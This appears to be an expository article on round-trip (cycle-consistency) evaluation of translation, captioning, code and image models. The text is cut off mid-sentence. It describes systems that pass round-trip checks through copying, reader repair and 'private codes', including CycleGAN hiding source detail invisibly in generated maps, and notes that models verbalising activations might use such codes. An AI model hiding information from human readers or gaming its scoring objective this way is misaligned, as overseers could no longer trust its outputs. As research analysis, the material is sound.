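# Cycle consistency as evidence of understanding in translation, captioning and code generation

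## What a round trip tests and what it leaves untested

A round-trip test converts an input into something else, rebuilds the input from the result alone, and compares the rebuilt version with the original. In the familiar case of translation, someone who needs a Russian text but can't read Russian has a program translate the English into Russian and back, then compares the two English versions. The same procedure applies to other conversions with a natural inverse. A model can describe code and then write code from the description, or caption a picture and then draw a picture from the caption. When the rebuilt input matches the original, the pair of conversions has *cycle consistency*.

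Software engineers test compression programs with round trips, checking that a compressed file decompresses to the original. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, applied this idea from software testing to language models that write code. The method is attractive because nobody has to write a reference translation or a model answer; the result is compared with the input. But specialists in machine translation have distrusted it. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, cites a warning from as early as 1990, along with websites that recommended the method to the public. Round-trip scores are still used, for example in *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark for language models.

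The *writer* is the model that makes the first conversion, the *intermediate* is what it produces, and the *reader* is the model that rebuilds the input from the intermediate. The writer and reader may be the same model with different prompts.

### The score

Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs and $Y$ the set of possible intermediates. The writer is a forward map $F: X \to Y$ and the reader is a backward map $G: Y \to X$. A similarity function $s(x, x')$ equals 1 when two inputs count as the same and 0 when they have nothing in common. The *reconstruction score* is the average similarity between an input and its rebuilt version:

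$$R(F,G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s(x,\; G(F(x)))\,\big]$$

The average runs over the test inputs $x$ and, when language models can answer the same input differently each time, over repeated samples from both models. Allamanis and colleagues, for instance, drew three descriptions of each piece of code and one reconstruction from each description.

In an example from Somers, the input $x$ is "The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak." A free online translator turned it into Russian, $F(x)$, and then back into English, $G(F(x))$, as "The spirit wishes, but the flesh is weak." The score for this result depends entirely on $s$, and the round trip cannot test anything that $s$ ignores. Exact matching would give it no credit, a measure that counts shared words would give it most of the credit, and a judge of meaning would probably give it nearly all. *M-GATE* uses judges of meaning, who score each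 returned sentence from 1 to 5 and can give the top mark even when the wording differs.

### Three things "understanding" could mean

If a high score is taken as a sign that the writer understood its input, "understood" could mean three things. It could mean that the intermediate retains the information in the input. It could mean that the intermediate expresses that information using meanings other people share, so that a Russian speaker would take from the Russian what an English speaker takes from the English. Or it could mean that the writer can use the content to answer questions about it, notice that it contradicts something else, or follow the directions it gives.

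A round trip tests retention. Suppose $G(F(x)) = x$ for every input, and suppose two different inputs $a$ and $b$ had the same intermediate. The reader $G$ would then return the same output for both, which cannot equal both $a$ and $b$. So different inputs must have different intermediates. This is a real but modest achievement for the writer $F$, since ZIP compression also keeps all inputs distinct.

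A round trip gives at best indirect evidence that a model can use the content. The test only requires the model to give the input back, and a model could do that without being able to do anything else with the content. Passing may still require some skill. A reader that cannot program will not rebuild a long function from a one-line description, so a pass there is evidence of programming ability, mostly the reader's.

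Most people who run a round trip care about shared meaning, because they intend to give the intermediate output to somebody. A proof limits what the score can show about shared meaning.

### The relabelling proof

Let $p$ be any one-to-one relabelling of the intermediates, meaning a rule that exchanges intermediates among themselves, with no two ending up in the same place, so that an inverse $p^{-1}$ can undo it. Build a new writer that applies $p$ after $F$, and a new reader that undoes $p$ before applying $G$:

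$$F' = p \circ F, \qquad G' = G \circ p^{-1}$$

Then for every input

$$G'(F'(x)) = G(p^{-1}(p(F(x)))) = G(F(x))$$

Both pairs produce the same reconstruction of each input, so $R(F',G') = R(F,G)$. This holds for any similarity measure $s$, any number of test items and models of any quality, so a better measure or more test sentences will not distinguish the two pairs.

Suppose a translator between English and Spanish always swaps "left" and "right" in both directions. It translates "Turn left at the church" as "Gire a la derecha en la iglesia", which is fluent Spanish but means "Turn right at the church." Translating this back into English swaps the words again and restores the original sentence exactly, so the round trip doesn't reveal the error.

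Requiring the intermediates to look natural as well would exclude only some of these pairs. It rules out relabellings that exchange "church" with "of", but not those that exchange one natural-looking item for another. The image-translation system CycleGAN requires its outputs to resemble real images of the target kind and each image to survive the trip there and back. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced the system, added the second requirement because a network trained under the first alone could match inputs to target images at random. Galanti, Benaim and Wolf's *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs* (2018) showed that the two requirements together still don't determine the matching. In its example, the inputs are photographs of shoes and the targets are line drawings of shoes. A writer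 that turns each shoe into the outline of a different shoe, with a reader that reverses the exchange, meets both requirements with zero error. *Guiding the One-to-one Mapping in CycleGAN via Optimal Transport* (2018) points out that $n$ items on each side have $n!$ one-to-one matchings (3,628,800 for ten shoes), all of them perfect by CycleGAN's standard.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one symmetry of the data. A symmetry here is a reshuffling of the data that leaves its overall statistics unchanged. The symmetries therefore account for everything the two requirements leave undecided. Swapping "left" and "right" is nearly a symmetry, since the two words occur in much the same sentences.

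The proof does require the reader to apply $p^{-1}$, which is part of $G'$. An *independent reader*, one that learned Spanish elsewhere and shares no convention with the writer, would translate the Spanish sentence as "Turn right at the church," and the score would drop.

Philosophers had versions of this argument decades earlier. W. V. Quine held that one can translate the same sentence as "There's a rabbit" or as "There are undetached rabbit parts", as long as the translation of the predicates changes to match. The two changes cancel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, and asking the speaker which one she meant does not help, since her answer needs translating too. Asking the swapped translator what "derecha" means fails in a similar way, because it will answer "left". Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's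 *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) presents it, reinterprets "cat" and "mat" so that they pick out cherries and trees in the actual world, while "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world. Putnam aimed this at the view that words correspond to a mind-independent world. David Lewis and others replied that reinterpreting a requirement until it comes out true is different from meeting it, and Putnam himself eventually rejected the wider argument. The relabelling proof holds whoever is right, because it needs much less. Quine's rival translations fit everything that speakers do, whereas the swapped translator would give drivers wrong directions.

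John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is about a different gap, the one between correct output and understanding. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book and passes correct Chinese answers out of a locked room. Searle concluded that a computer running a program can appear to understand a language without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions an earlier story about translation, by Anatoly Dneprov (1961). In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Because the output is right in both stories, a bilingual reader could not resolve Searle's doubt by checking it, though the same check would expose the left-right translator.

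### What a failure shows

A bad reconstruction has at least three possible explanations, including a mistake by the writer and a mistake by the reader. Somers gives a clear example of a reader's mistake. "Select this link to look at our home page" was translated into quite acceptable Italian, apart from a possible gender error, but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Anyone judging the Italian by the returned English would have rejected a usable translation. *M-GATE* gives 3 out of 5 to the returned sentence "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match" because the implied accusation is missing, but the score doesn't show on which leg it was lost.

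The remaining explanation for a failed round trip is that the conversion properly discarded detail, so nobody made a mistake. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". "She is a doctor" becomes "O bir doktor", and a reader without context has to guess which pronoun was meant. If the sentence comes back as "He is a doctor", the Turkish was still correct. Captions discard far more, and a caption detailed enough to let someone redraw every leaf on a tree would be a bad caption. Somers observes that even two human translators would not be expected to return a text word for word.

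A faithful translation often cannot earn a perfect round-trip score. Turkish pronouns don't mark gender, so if half of the test sentences about doctors say "she", a round trip through ordinary Turkish will recover the right pronoun only about half of the time. To score higher, the translation system must encode the gender somewhere in the Turkish. It can write "woman doctor" every time, which is clumsy, or it can hide the gender in a signal that the back-translation system detects but a human reader would miss.

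### How wrong intermediates pass

A *false pass* is a round trip that succeeds even though the intermediate is wrong, meaningless or merely copied. The simplest cause is *copying*, in which part of the input is left unconverted. Somers put "tit for tat" through an online translator and got "melharuco para o tat". The Portuguese is meaningless because "tit" was translated as the bird and "tat" was left unchanged, yet it translated back to "tit for tat", a perfect score. In the extreme case, the writer ignores its instructions and copies the whole input, and the reader only has to repeat it.

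A *private code* is a convention between writer and reader that carries information through something other than the intermediate's ordinary meaning. Suppose the Turkish writer puts two spaces after "O" when the doctor is a woman and one space when the doctor is a man. The reader can then recover every pronoun, but a Turkish speaker sees a normal sentence that doesn't reveal the doctor's sex. The swapped "left" and "right" are also a private code, and a more harmful one because their public meaning is false. Image translation models have produced pictures containing such hidden signals, and models that put another model's internal activations into words might also use private codes.

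*Reader repair* occurs when the reader corrects the writer's error, which can happen without collusion between them. If the writer renders "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level" with 10 in place of 100, a reader that knows some physics may restore the 100, and comparing the result with the original won't reveal the error. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of translated operator manuals for farm machinery, lists this among the known weaknesses of back-translation, because the backward system can recover the source's content and make a wrong translation look correct. A reader with better general knowledge can repair more errors, so improving the reader can make the test worse at finding the writer's errors.

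Allamanis and colleagues proposed a control for one form of repair. They run the reader a second time with an uninformative intermediate $\varepsilon$, such as the bare comment "TODO: Implement.", and subtract what it scores:

$$L = R(F,G) - \mathbb{E}\big[\,s(x,\; G(\varepsilon))\,\big]$$

If the reader scores 0.60 with the empty comment and 0.65 with the real description, the description contributed 0.05 and the reader's guesswork accounts for the other 0.60. This difference, $L$, is called the forward lift. It exposes an intermediate that carries almost no information. It does not expose the boiling-point error, because the faulty sentence still identifies water as the subject, which an empty sentence does not, and so it gets a large lift. Copying and private codes also score well because they deliver information to the reader.

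### How much a pass is worth

How much a pass should raise confidence in an intermediate depends on how often wrong intermediates pass, which the reconstruction score does not measure. Suppose that 70% of a writer's intermediates are right and that 90% of the right ones pass. Out of 1,000 intermediates, 700 are right and 630 of those pass. If 30% of the 300 wrong ones also pass, that adds 90, and the share of right ones among all passes is 630/720, so a pass raises confidence from 70% to 87.5%. If 85% of the wrong ones pass, that adds 255, and the share is 630/885, or about 71%, so a pass raises confidence by about one point.

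In general, with $f$ for the pass rate of wrong intermediates,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 f}$$

and the same reasoning gives the chance that an intermediate is right after it has failed.

| Wrong intermediates that pass ($f$) | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 85% | 71.2% | 60.9% |
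| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 98% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

When wrong intermediates pass 90% of the time, they pass as often as right ones, so neither a pass nor a failure is informative. The relabelling proof describes this case, in which every wrong intermediate is a relabelled version of a right one. In the bottom row, a failure is evidence that the intermediate is right. This can happen when most errors come from copying the source instead of translating it, because copied text survives the round trip intact while a real translation loses a little.

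To estimate $f$, a tester can take intermediates known to be right, damage them on purpose (by changing a number, dropping a "not" or replacing "left" with "right", for example) and count how many still pass. The estimate covers only the kinds of damage the tester thought of, so it excludes any private code the tester doesn't know about. People who use round trips informally have no estimate of $f$, but may trust the result anyway. *INVAR-Agri* cites an experiment with 52 users of machine translation in which seeing the back-translation raised their confidence but did not change the quality of their translations.

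### Measuring with the score and training on it

So far we have used the score to measure models trained in some other way. Developers can also train on the score, adjusting the writer and reader to raise $R$, as CycleGAN does with its cycle requirement. Training on the score changes $f$. Nothing in particular would lead a translation model that learned Spanish from Spanish texts to swap "left" and "right", and without joint training, it and a reader have no way to develop a shared convention for the spacing of Turkish pronouns. Allamanis and colleagues accordingly think that models trained by common methods are unlikely to recite the input, but warn that this "can arise naturally" when the round-trip score is the training objective.

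Training on the round-trip score encourages some kinds of false pass but not others. It favours copying and private codes, which can score higher than a correct intermediate because they preserve detail that a correct one would drop. A relabelled pair only ties with the correct pair, so which of the two training finds depends on something other than the score.

It remains partly open what else leads these systems to the intended map. Galanti and colleagues attribute the practical success of unpaired image translation to a "simplicity hypothesis", which holds that networks tend to find the least complex map that fits and that this map is usually the intended one. As a check, they propose training a second network to fit the data equally well while differing as much as possible from the first. If the two end up far apart, the requirements do not determine the answer. However, Moriakov and colleagues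 found that a CycleGAN asked to translate a collection of images into the same collection could learn to reshuffle it, even though leaving every image unchanged would also have met the requirements. *Guiding the One-to-one Mapping in CycleGAN via Optimal Transport* also reports that the learned matching changes with the random starting point. Simplicity seems a reasonable explanation for shoes, where a photograph and its own outline share a shape and any other pairing takes more work to compute. But it would not stop a system that learns from unpaired texts from swapping "left" and "right", since one arbitrary word is as simple as the other.

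## Translating a text into another language and back

Psychologists were translating texts into another language and back by hand long before machines could. To give an English questionnaire to people in Mexico, a researcher has one bilingual person translate it into Spanish and another, who hasn't seen the English, translate the Spanish back into English. Richard Brislin's *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970) helped make this a standard check on translated questionnaires.

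Brislin also warned that a back-translation could match the original even when the translation was poor. Bilinguals share habits for translating words that don't quite correspond. "Amigo" and "friend" cover different ranges of relationships, but most bilinguals translate each as the other, so the back-translation hides the difference. A skilled back-translator can also make sense of badly written Spanish. And a translator who keeps English grammar in the Spanish produces a text that is easy to translate back but awkward for anyone who speaks only Spanish. These three problems are the human counterparts of private codes, reader repair and copying.

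Later survey researchers objected that someone should judge the Spanish translation itself rather than the back-translation, because respondents will read the Spanish. The European Social Survey instead uses teams of translators who draft versions independently, then meet with a reviewer to settle the differences. Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, quote Crystal (2004), who called back-translation unreliable as quality control. Crystal still accepted it for technical documents and for cases where nobody fluent in the target language is available, which is the situation of most people who try a round trip on a machine translator.

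### Scoring by shared words

Somers tested whether such users could use round trips to identify the best free online translator. He took four texts of about 100 sentences each: French web pages from the tourist offices of Marseilles and the ski resort of Barèges, and two extracts from European Parliament proceedings. The forward translations were from French to English or from English to German. Five systems translated each text there and back, giving 20 round trips. Somers scored each forward translation against a reference translation and each returned text against the original, then checked whether the two scores were correlated.

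His main score was BLEU, which counts how many of the word sequences in a machine's output also occur in a reference text. Counting alone would not penalise output that leaves things out, so, as *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) explains, BLEU also marks down output that is much shorter than the reference. In its usual form,

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)\,\big(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\big)^{1/4}$$

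where $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that appear in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. An exact match scores 1.

Forward and round-trip BLEU scores had almost no correlation (−0.04). For the F-score, another word-matching measure, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers thought too low to be useful. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward translation ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip. The returned text often scored higher than the forward translation, especially when the forward translation was bad.

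He then tested whether a round trip could at least show which texts are hard for a machine to translate. Using a single mid-ranking system, he compared three of the earlier texts with three easy ones (Goldilocks, Canadian weather forecasts and tourist phrases). Forward scores were somewhat higher for the easy texts, but round-trip scores were about the same for all six, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.31.

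Somers's explanation was that these systems translated word for word when they could not analyse a sentence, and a word-for-word translation is easy to reverse. One sentence that began "All of us here are pleased that the courts have acquitted him" came back from German beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". The full sentence still earned a BLEU score of 0.59 because about two thirds of the original words remained. Van Zaanen and Zwarts (2006) reached the same negative conclusion in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, even after combining several systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors.

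Somers suspected that BLEU was part of the problem and wanted to repeat the work with human ratings. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, supports his suspicion by arguing that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

Aiken and Park had a human rater score translations of ten English passages that went through Korean, and found a correlation of 0.65 between round-trip and one-way ratings. For the round trips, Google translated the English into Korean and back. For the "one-way" translations, it translated human-written Korean into English. Both ended with the same Korean-to-English step, and nobody rated Google's Korean, so the correlation is little evidence of whether round-trip ratings reflect the quality of Google's English-to-Korean translation.

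### A copied word and a good idiom

Suppose two systems translate "The firm reclassified the shares on Monday" into German. One can't translate "reclassified" and leaves it in English. The other translates the whole sentence correctly, but the wording is slightly different when its German is translated back into English.

| German version | Forward BLEU | Returned English | Round-trip BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
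| Die Firma reclassified die Aktien am Montag | 0.37 | The firm reclassified the shares on Monday | 1.00 |
| Die Firma stufte die Aktien am Montag neu ein | 1.00 | The company regraded the shares on Monday | 0.43 |

The round-trip scores rank the two systems in the opposite order to the forward scores, which use the second German sentence as the reference. The round-trip score of 0.43 comes from matching the returned sentence against the original, which share five of seven words, three of six pairs, two of five triples and one of four four-word sequences.

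Idioms can also make a bad translation score higher than a good one, even when nothing is copied. A good German translation of "It's raining cats and dogs" is "Es regnet in Strömen", which might come back as "It's pouring" and score zero because the two English sentences share no pair of words. The literal "Es regnet Katzen und Hunde" would puzzle a German reader but translate back into exactly the original English.

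Round-trip BLEU can give low scores to good translations that come back reworded and high scores to bad ones whose words were never properly translated. Researchers have since worked on both problems, mostly separately.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

An early fix, by Rapp (2009), was to match sequences of characters instead of words, so that compounds and different endings of the same word would earn partial credit. Rapp thought the results went some way towards refuting the belief that round trips are unsuitable for evaluation.

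Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, dropped word matching altogether. They used language models that convert a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. One of their scores, SBERT, is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings $u$ and $v$ of the original and returned sentences:

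$$s(x, x') = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

BERTScore compares embeddings of word fragments and gives rarer fragments more weight. In one example, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." Round-trip BLEU ranked that sentence 1,947th of 1,997, and SBERT ranked it 1,001st. Changes in word order cause similar trouble. In *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021), a sentence about a visit to the philosopher Husserl "in 1934" came back with the date at the front and its meaning intact.

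Moon and colleagues tested the scores on systems from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition in which people rate the entries. Their 15 language directions paired English with Czech, German, Finnish, Gujarati, Kazakh, Lithuanian, Russian and Chinese, omitting Czech to English. These are the correlations between the scores and the human ratings of whole systems:

| Direction | Round-trip BLEU | Round-trip BERTScore | Ordinary BLEU, with a reference translation |
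|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, average of 7 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Out of English, average of 8 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| English to German | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| English to Czech | −0.63 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| English to Chinese | −0.60 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

This is a large improvement, and on average it beat the best earlier method that needed no reference. But the correlations varied widely. They were highest where the competing systems differed most in quality, and tended to fall towards zero or below when only the best few systems were compared. The method is also much less useful for checking a single sentence than for comparing many systems, because its sentence-level agreement with human judgments averaged only 0.12 into English and 0.27 out of it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

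Scoring by meaning also fails to catch false passes. The copied "reclassified" and the literal cats and dogs come back word for word, so they get full marks on every sensible measure. Moon and colleagues also mention a case of reader repair, in which "Kim Jong Un" becomes "Kim" in the translation and "Kim Jong Un" again on return. They suggest that back-translation systems trained on the competition's own data may hide faults in this way. A reader has to be competent, but extra skill beyond that did not improve the test. When they tried eight readers on the English-to-German systems, the weakest gave the lowest BERTScore correlation, 0.79, but Google's, the strongest translator by BLEU, did no better than Microsoft's.

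### Removing the copied words

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* that copying had caused the old negative results. Statistical systems of Somers's era, which combined phrases from a table of known translations, commonly copied unknown words into their output unchanged. To test the idea, the researchers trained statistical systems to translate German, Czech and French to and from English. They ran the systems in two settings, one that copied unknown words into the output and one that dropped them.

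| Direction | Rank correlation with copying | Rank correlation without copying |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Czech to English | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.40 | 1.00 |

The figures are correlations between the systems' rankings by forward BLEU and by round-trip BLEU, and all of them rise when the copying stops. Zhuo and colleagues also report ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which rise from about −0.9 or −1.0 to about +1.0, but these look too strong to be reliable. For French to English with copying, the Pearson correlation is −1.00 and the rank correlation is +0.20, which can happen only if one or two extreme systems dominate the calculation. The rank correlations are safer evidence, though they are based on few systems.

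Neural translators, which replaced the statistical ones, copy fewer words from the input. In German–English tests, about 9% of the words in a neural system's output matched the input, compared with 17% to 21% for a statistical system. Most of the neural system's matches were names that are the same in both languages.

Copying can't be the only problem with round-trip scores. Moon and colleagues compared round-trip BLEU with human ratings for statistical systems from 2012 and neural ones from 2019. If copying were the main problem, the correlation should have been higher for the neural systems. It rose from 0.52 to 0.80 for English to German, but fell from 0.53 to 0.13 for German to English and from 0.26 to −0.63 for English to Czech. The finding by Zhuo and colleagues could still hold, because they measured forward quality with BLEU. Without copying, one word-overlap score may predict another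 quite well and still predict human ratings badly.

### Predicting the forward score

If round-trip and forward scores move together, it should be possible to estimate the second from the first. Zhuo and colleagues fitted a linear formula for translation from language A to language B:

$$\text{forward score}_{A \to B} \approx w_1\, S_{A \to B \to A} + w_2\, S_{B \to A \to B} + \beta$$

The two $S$ terms are round-trip scores, one starting from text in A and the other from text in B. The weights were fitted on language pairs that have reference translations, and the formula was then applied elsewhere. The data covered 33 languages, 20 of them available for fitting. For BLEU, the predictions for the system used in the fitting had a correlation of 0.94 with the true scores and an average error of 1.8 points out of 100. For a different system, the correlation was 0.95 and the average error was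 3.9 points. The predictions also remained accurate for pairs in which neither language was used in the fitting.

These figures cover many language pairs, some much harder than others, which makes high correlations easier to get. Ranking five systems on the same language pair is a stricter test. On ten pairs from the 2020 WMT competition, the average correlation was 0.86 when the round trip started from text in the target language, B, and 0.58 when it started from text in A. This is probably because a round trip from B ends with the A-to-B translation being tested, and the result can be compared with a real B text. Someone who can't read B usually has only the A text, and so has the weaker version of the test. Results were also mixed for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. For translation from medium-resource into low-resource languages, the correlation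 for the system used in the fitting was only 0.22.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested statistical systems that copy unknown words, which can inflate round-trip scores. When they compared two of these with three to five other systems, ordinary round-trip scores had a correlation of −0.30 to −0.40 with true quality. Translating each system's output back with every other system and averaging the scores raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.98. In 2006, van Zaanen and Zwarts had found that pooling results across systems did not make the method reliable, perhaps because the systems of that time behaved similarly.

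### Training on the cycle

Paired translations are much scarcer than text in a single language, so developers began using the return translation to create training data. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2016), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch started with sentences in the target language. To improve an English-to-German system, they used a German-to-English system to translate real German sentences into English, then trained the English-to-German system to produce the original German from that English. Researchers call this back-translation too, though its purpose is different. People wrote the German that the system learns to produce, so mistakes in the machine's English affect only the input. The German-to-English system was itself trained on paired translations beforehand, which keeps most of its output from being copied German.

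Dual learning, which He and colleagues introduced in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016), trains on the whole loop. One model translates an English sentence $x$ into French, $y$, and another tries to recover $x$. The training reward has two parts:

$$\text{reward} = \alpha\, \log P_{\text{French}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\, \log P(x \mid y)$$

Copying the English would make recovery easy and maximise the second part of the reward. But the first part comes from a separate model of French, which gives English sentences a very low probability, so copying lowers that part of the reward. The translation models also begin with some training on paired text, about a tenth of the usual amount in the best-known experiment, so they start out translating. This initial training also matters because, as the relabelling proof implies, the reward doesn't distinguish a correct translation from one that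 consistently swaps "gauche" and "droite", since both are equally good French.

*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and bases the reward only on the round trip. It acknowledges that a model trained this way could produce nonsense in the target language while the English it translates back improves. The forward translations therefore need an independent check. Compared with reference translations, using a score that matches characters and words, they improved for every language tested and for both model sizes. The method did particularly well on very low-resource languages, but ordinary back-translation was usually still the strongest method for better-supported languages such as Russian.

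### Language models and languages with little data

Large language models changed the reason for using round trips. The translation benchmark *M-GATE* uses them because language models judge text inconsistently in many languages but are much more dependable when comparing two English sentences. It translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back. The return translation is a separate request with no context, so the model can't copy the original.

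*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) makes the test harder by repeating it. A model translates a paragraph into French, Spanish or German and back three times, each time starting from the previous result. An embedding score then compares the last version with the first. Small losses add up over repeated trips. Between one trip and three, the score dropped by 24.6% for the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B and by 1.9% for Qwen-2.5-72B. In one case, a smaller Qwen model translated a paragraph of about 290 tokens (words or pieces of words) into French and back, and the result had only about 40. Repetition exposes errors of that kind, but it does not expose a consistent swap of two words, however many trips the model makes.

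The scores correlated at above 0.8 with automatic rankings from WMT 2024 for Czech–Ukrainian and for English–Chinese, but each comparison included only six models. For Czech–Ukrainian, Phi-3-Medium scored 44.9 and the others scored between 95.9 and 98.1. Without Phi-3-Medium, the correlation with CometKiwi, one of the WMT measures, is about 0.68. Scores also depended on the choice of text. LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 71.9 on paragraphs written by one model and 30.8 on paragraphs written by another, which moved it from above the smaller LLaMA model to well below it. Hong and colleagues ran the same procedure on programs, where one model's score rose between the second and third round trips, possibly because it was fixing its own earlier bugs.

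The strongest recent case for the method comes from Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They compared how six model configurations ranked on round-trip scores and on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair, giving a correlation of 0.94. For the same models, the correlation between a multilingual mathematics benchmark and LMArena was −0.09. This is good evidence that round trips measure something users care about, at least in the seven languages compared (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish).

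None of those seven is a low-resource language, but the benchmark's most dramatic results come from low-resource languages. In its main test, models translate 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each and then back into English. A judge model deducts points for errors, and the pass mark is 80 out of 100. On the well-resourced chains, 97% of the best model's texts passed. On the two low-resource chains, its average pass rate was 59%, and the next-best model's was 32%. On the chain through Quechua and Guarani, the best model's pass rate was 40%, and no other model's was above 15%. Failures this frequent show that something is going badly wrong, but a chain doesn't show which language the meaning was lost in.

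Skorobogat and colleagues also set out to answer Somers's objections. They wrote 60 sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar, and found that models ranked much as they did on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95. But both rankings use round-trip scores, so a model whose errors vanish on the way back would do well on both. Their manual inspection of the translations addresses the objection more directly. It suggested that stronger models, when told to translate faithfully, often carry an awkward phrase back into English without repairing it. If that holds up in larger samples, telling the reader to translate faithfully would be a simple control on reader repair.

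There is only modest evidence that back-translation helps identify individual bad translations. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on models' English translations of 3,000 passages in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by translating them back into Pali. Checking the 20% of passages with the worst round-trip scores would have caught 139 of roughly 207 major errors, while checking a random 20% would have caught about 41. But a simpler score, based mostly on how unusual the source passage was, caught 147 and needed fewer calls to a model. The sample deliberately included many risky passages, which made errors easier for both methods to find. Back-translation seems to have helped physicians more. In a study that *INVAR-Agri* cites, it revealed a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than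 an automatic quality estimate did.

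## Image translation that hid its source in the output

Images have far more room than sentences for a private code. The best-documented case is CycleGAN, a 2017 system that converts one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras or aerial photographs into street maps. Matched pairs would make this an ordinary learning problem, but they aren't always available. For example, nobody has photographs of the scenes Monet painted, taken as he painted them. CycleGAN instead learns from two unmatched collections and relies on a round trip to connect them.

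### Four networks and one objective

CycleGAN trains four neural networks together. Two of them, the generators, do the converting: $F$ turns photographs into maps and $G$ turns maps into photographs. On a trip that starts from a photograph, $F$ is the writer and $G$ is the reader. The other two are discriminators, which learn to tell real pictures from generated ones. $D_Y(y)$ is the estimated probability that $y$ is a real map, and $D_X$ does the same job for photographs. For maps, the realism part of the objective is

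$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(F, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(F(x)))]$$

Training adjusts $D_Y$ to make this large, by giving real maps high probabilities and generated maps low ones. It adjusts $F$ to make it small, by producing maps that $D_Y$ scores as real. The cycle loss adds up the differences in colour between each picture and its rebuilt version, in both directions:

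$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(F, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert_1$$

The full objective puts these together:

$$\min_{F,\,G}\; \max_{D_X,\, D_Y}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(F, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(G, D_X) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(F, G)$$

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* sets $\lambda$ to 10 and replaces the logarithms with squared errors to make training more stable. Neither discriminator receives a photograph together with its map, so only the cycle loss connects the photograph to the map.

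CycleGAN's developers tested what each part of the system contributes by converting street photographs into label maps, which use one flat colour for each type of object, such as road or cars. The full system labelled 58% of pixels correctly, compared with 10% without the discriminators. Without the cycle loss, it still labelled 53% correctly, although it produced the same label map for every photograph. The score presumably stayed close to the full system's because street scenes look so alike.

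To test the other direction, from label maps to photographs, the developers ran an independent, off-the-shelf labelling network on the generated photographs. It recovered the right label for 52% of the pixels in CycleGAN's photographs, compared with 71% for a system trained on matched pairs. CycleGAN's own reconstructions looked much better, and were often close to the original images even when an aerial photograph had been converted to a street map and back. This is odd, because a street map doesn't record roof colours or tree positions.

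### Black dots on a white roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, worked out how the system did it. (Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another.) They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a photograph from outside the training set that included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. That area was solid grey on the generated map, but the dots reappeared in their original positions in the rebuilt photograph.

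Chu and colleagues looked for the missing dots in the generated map using adaptive histogram equalisation, a standard technique that increases contrast within each small area of an image. It revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way did not show this texture.

They then disturbed the map with random noise $z$ and measured how much the rebuilt photograph changed:

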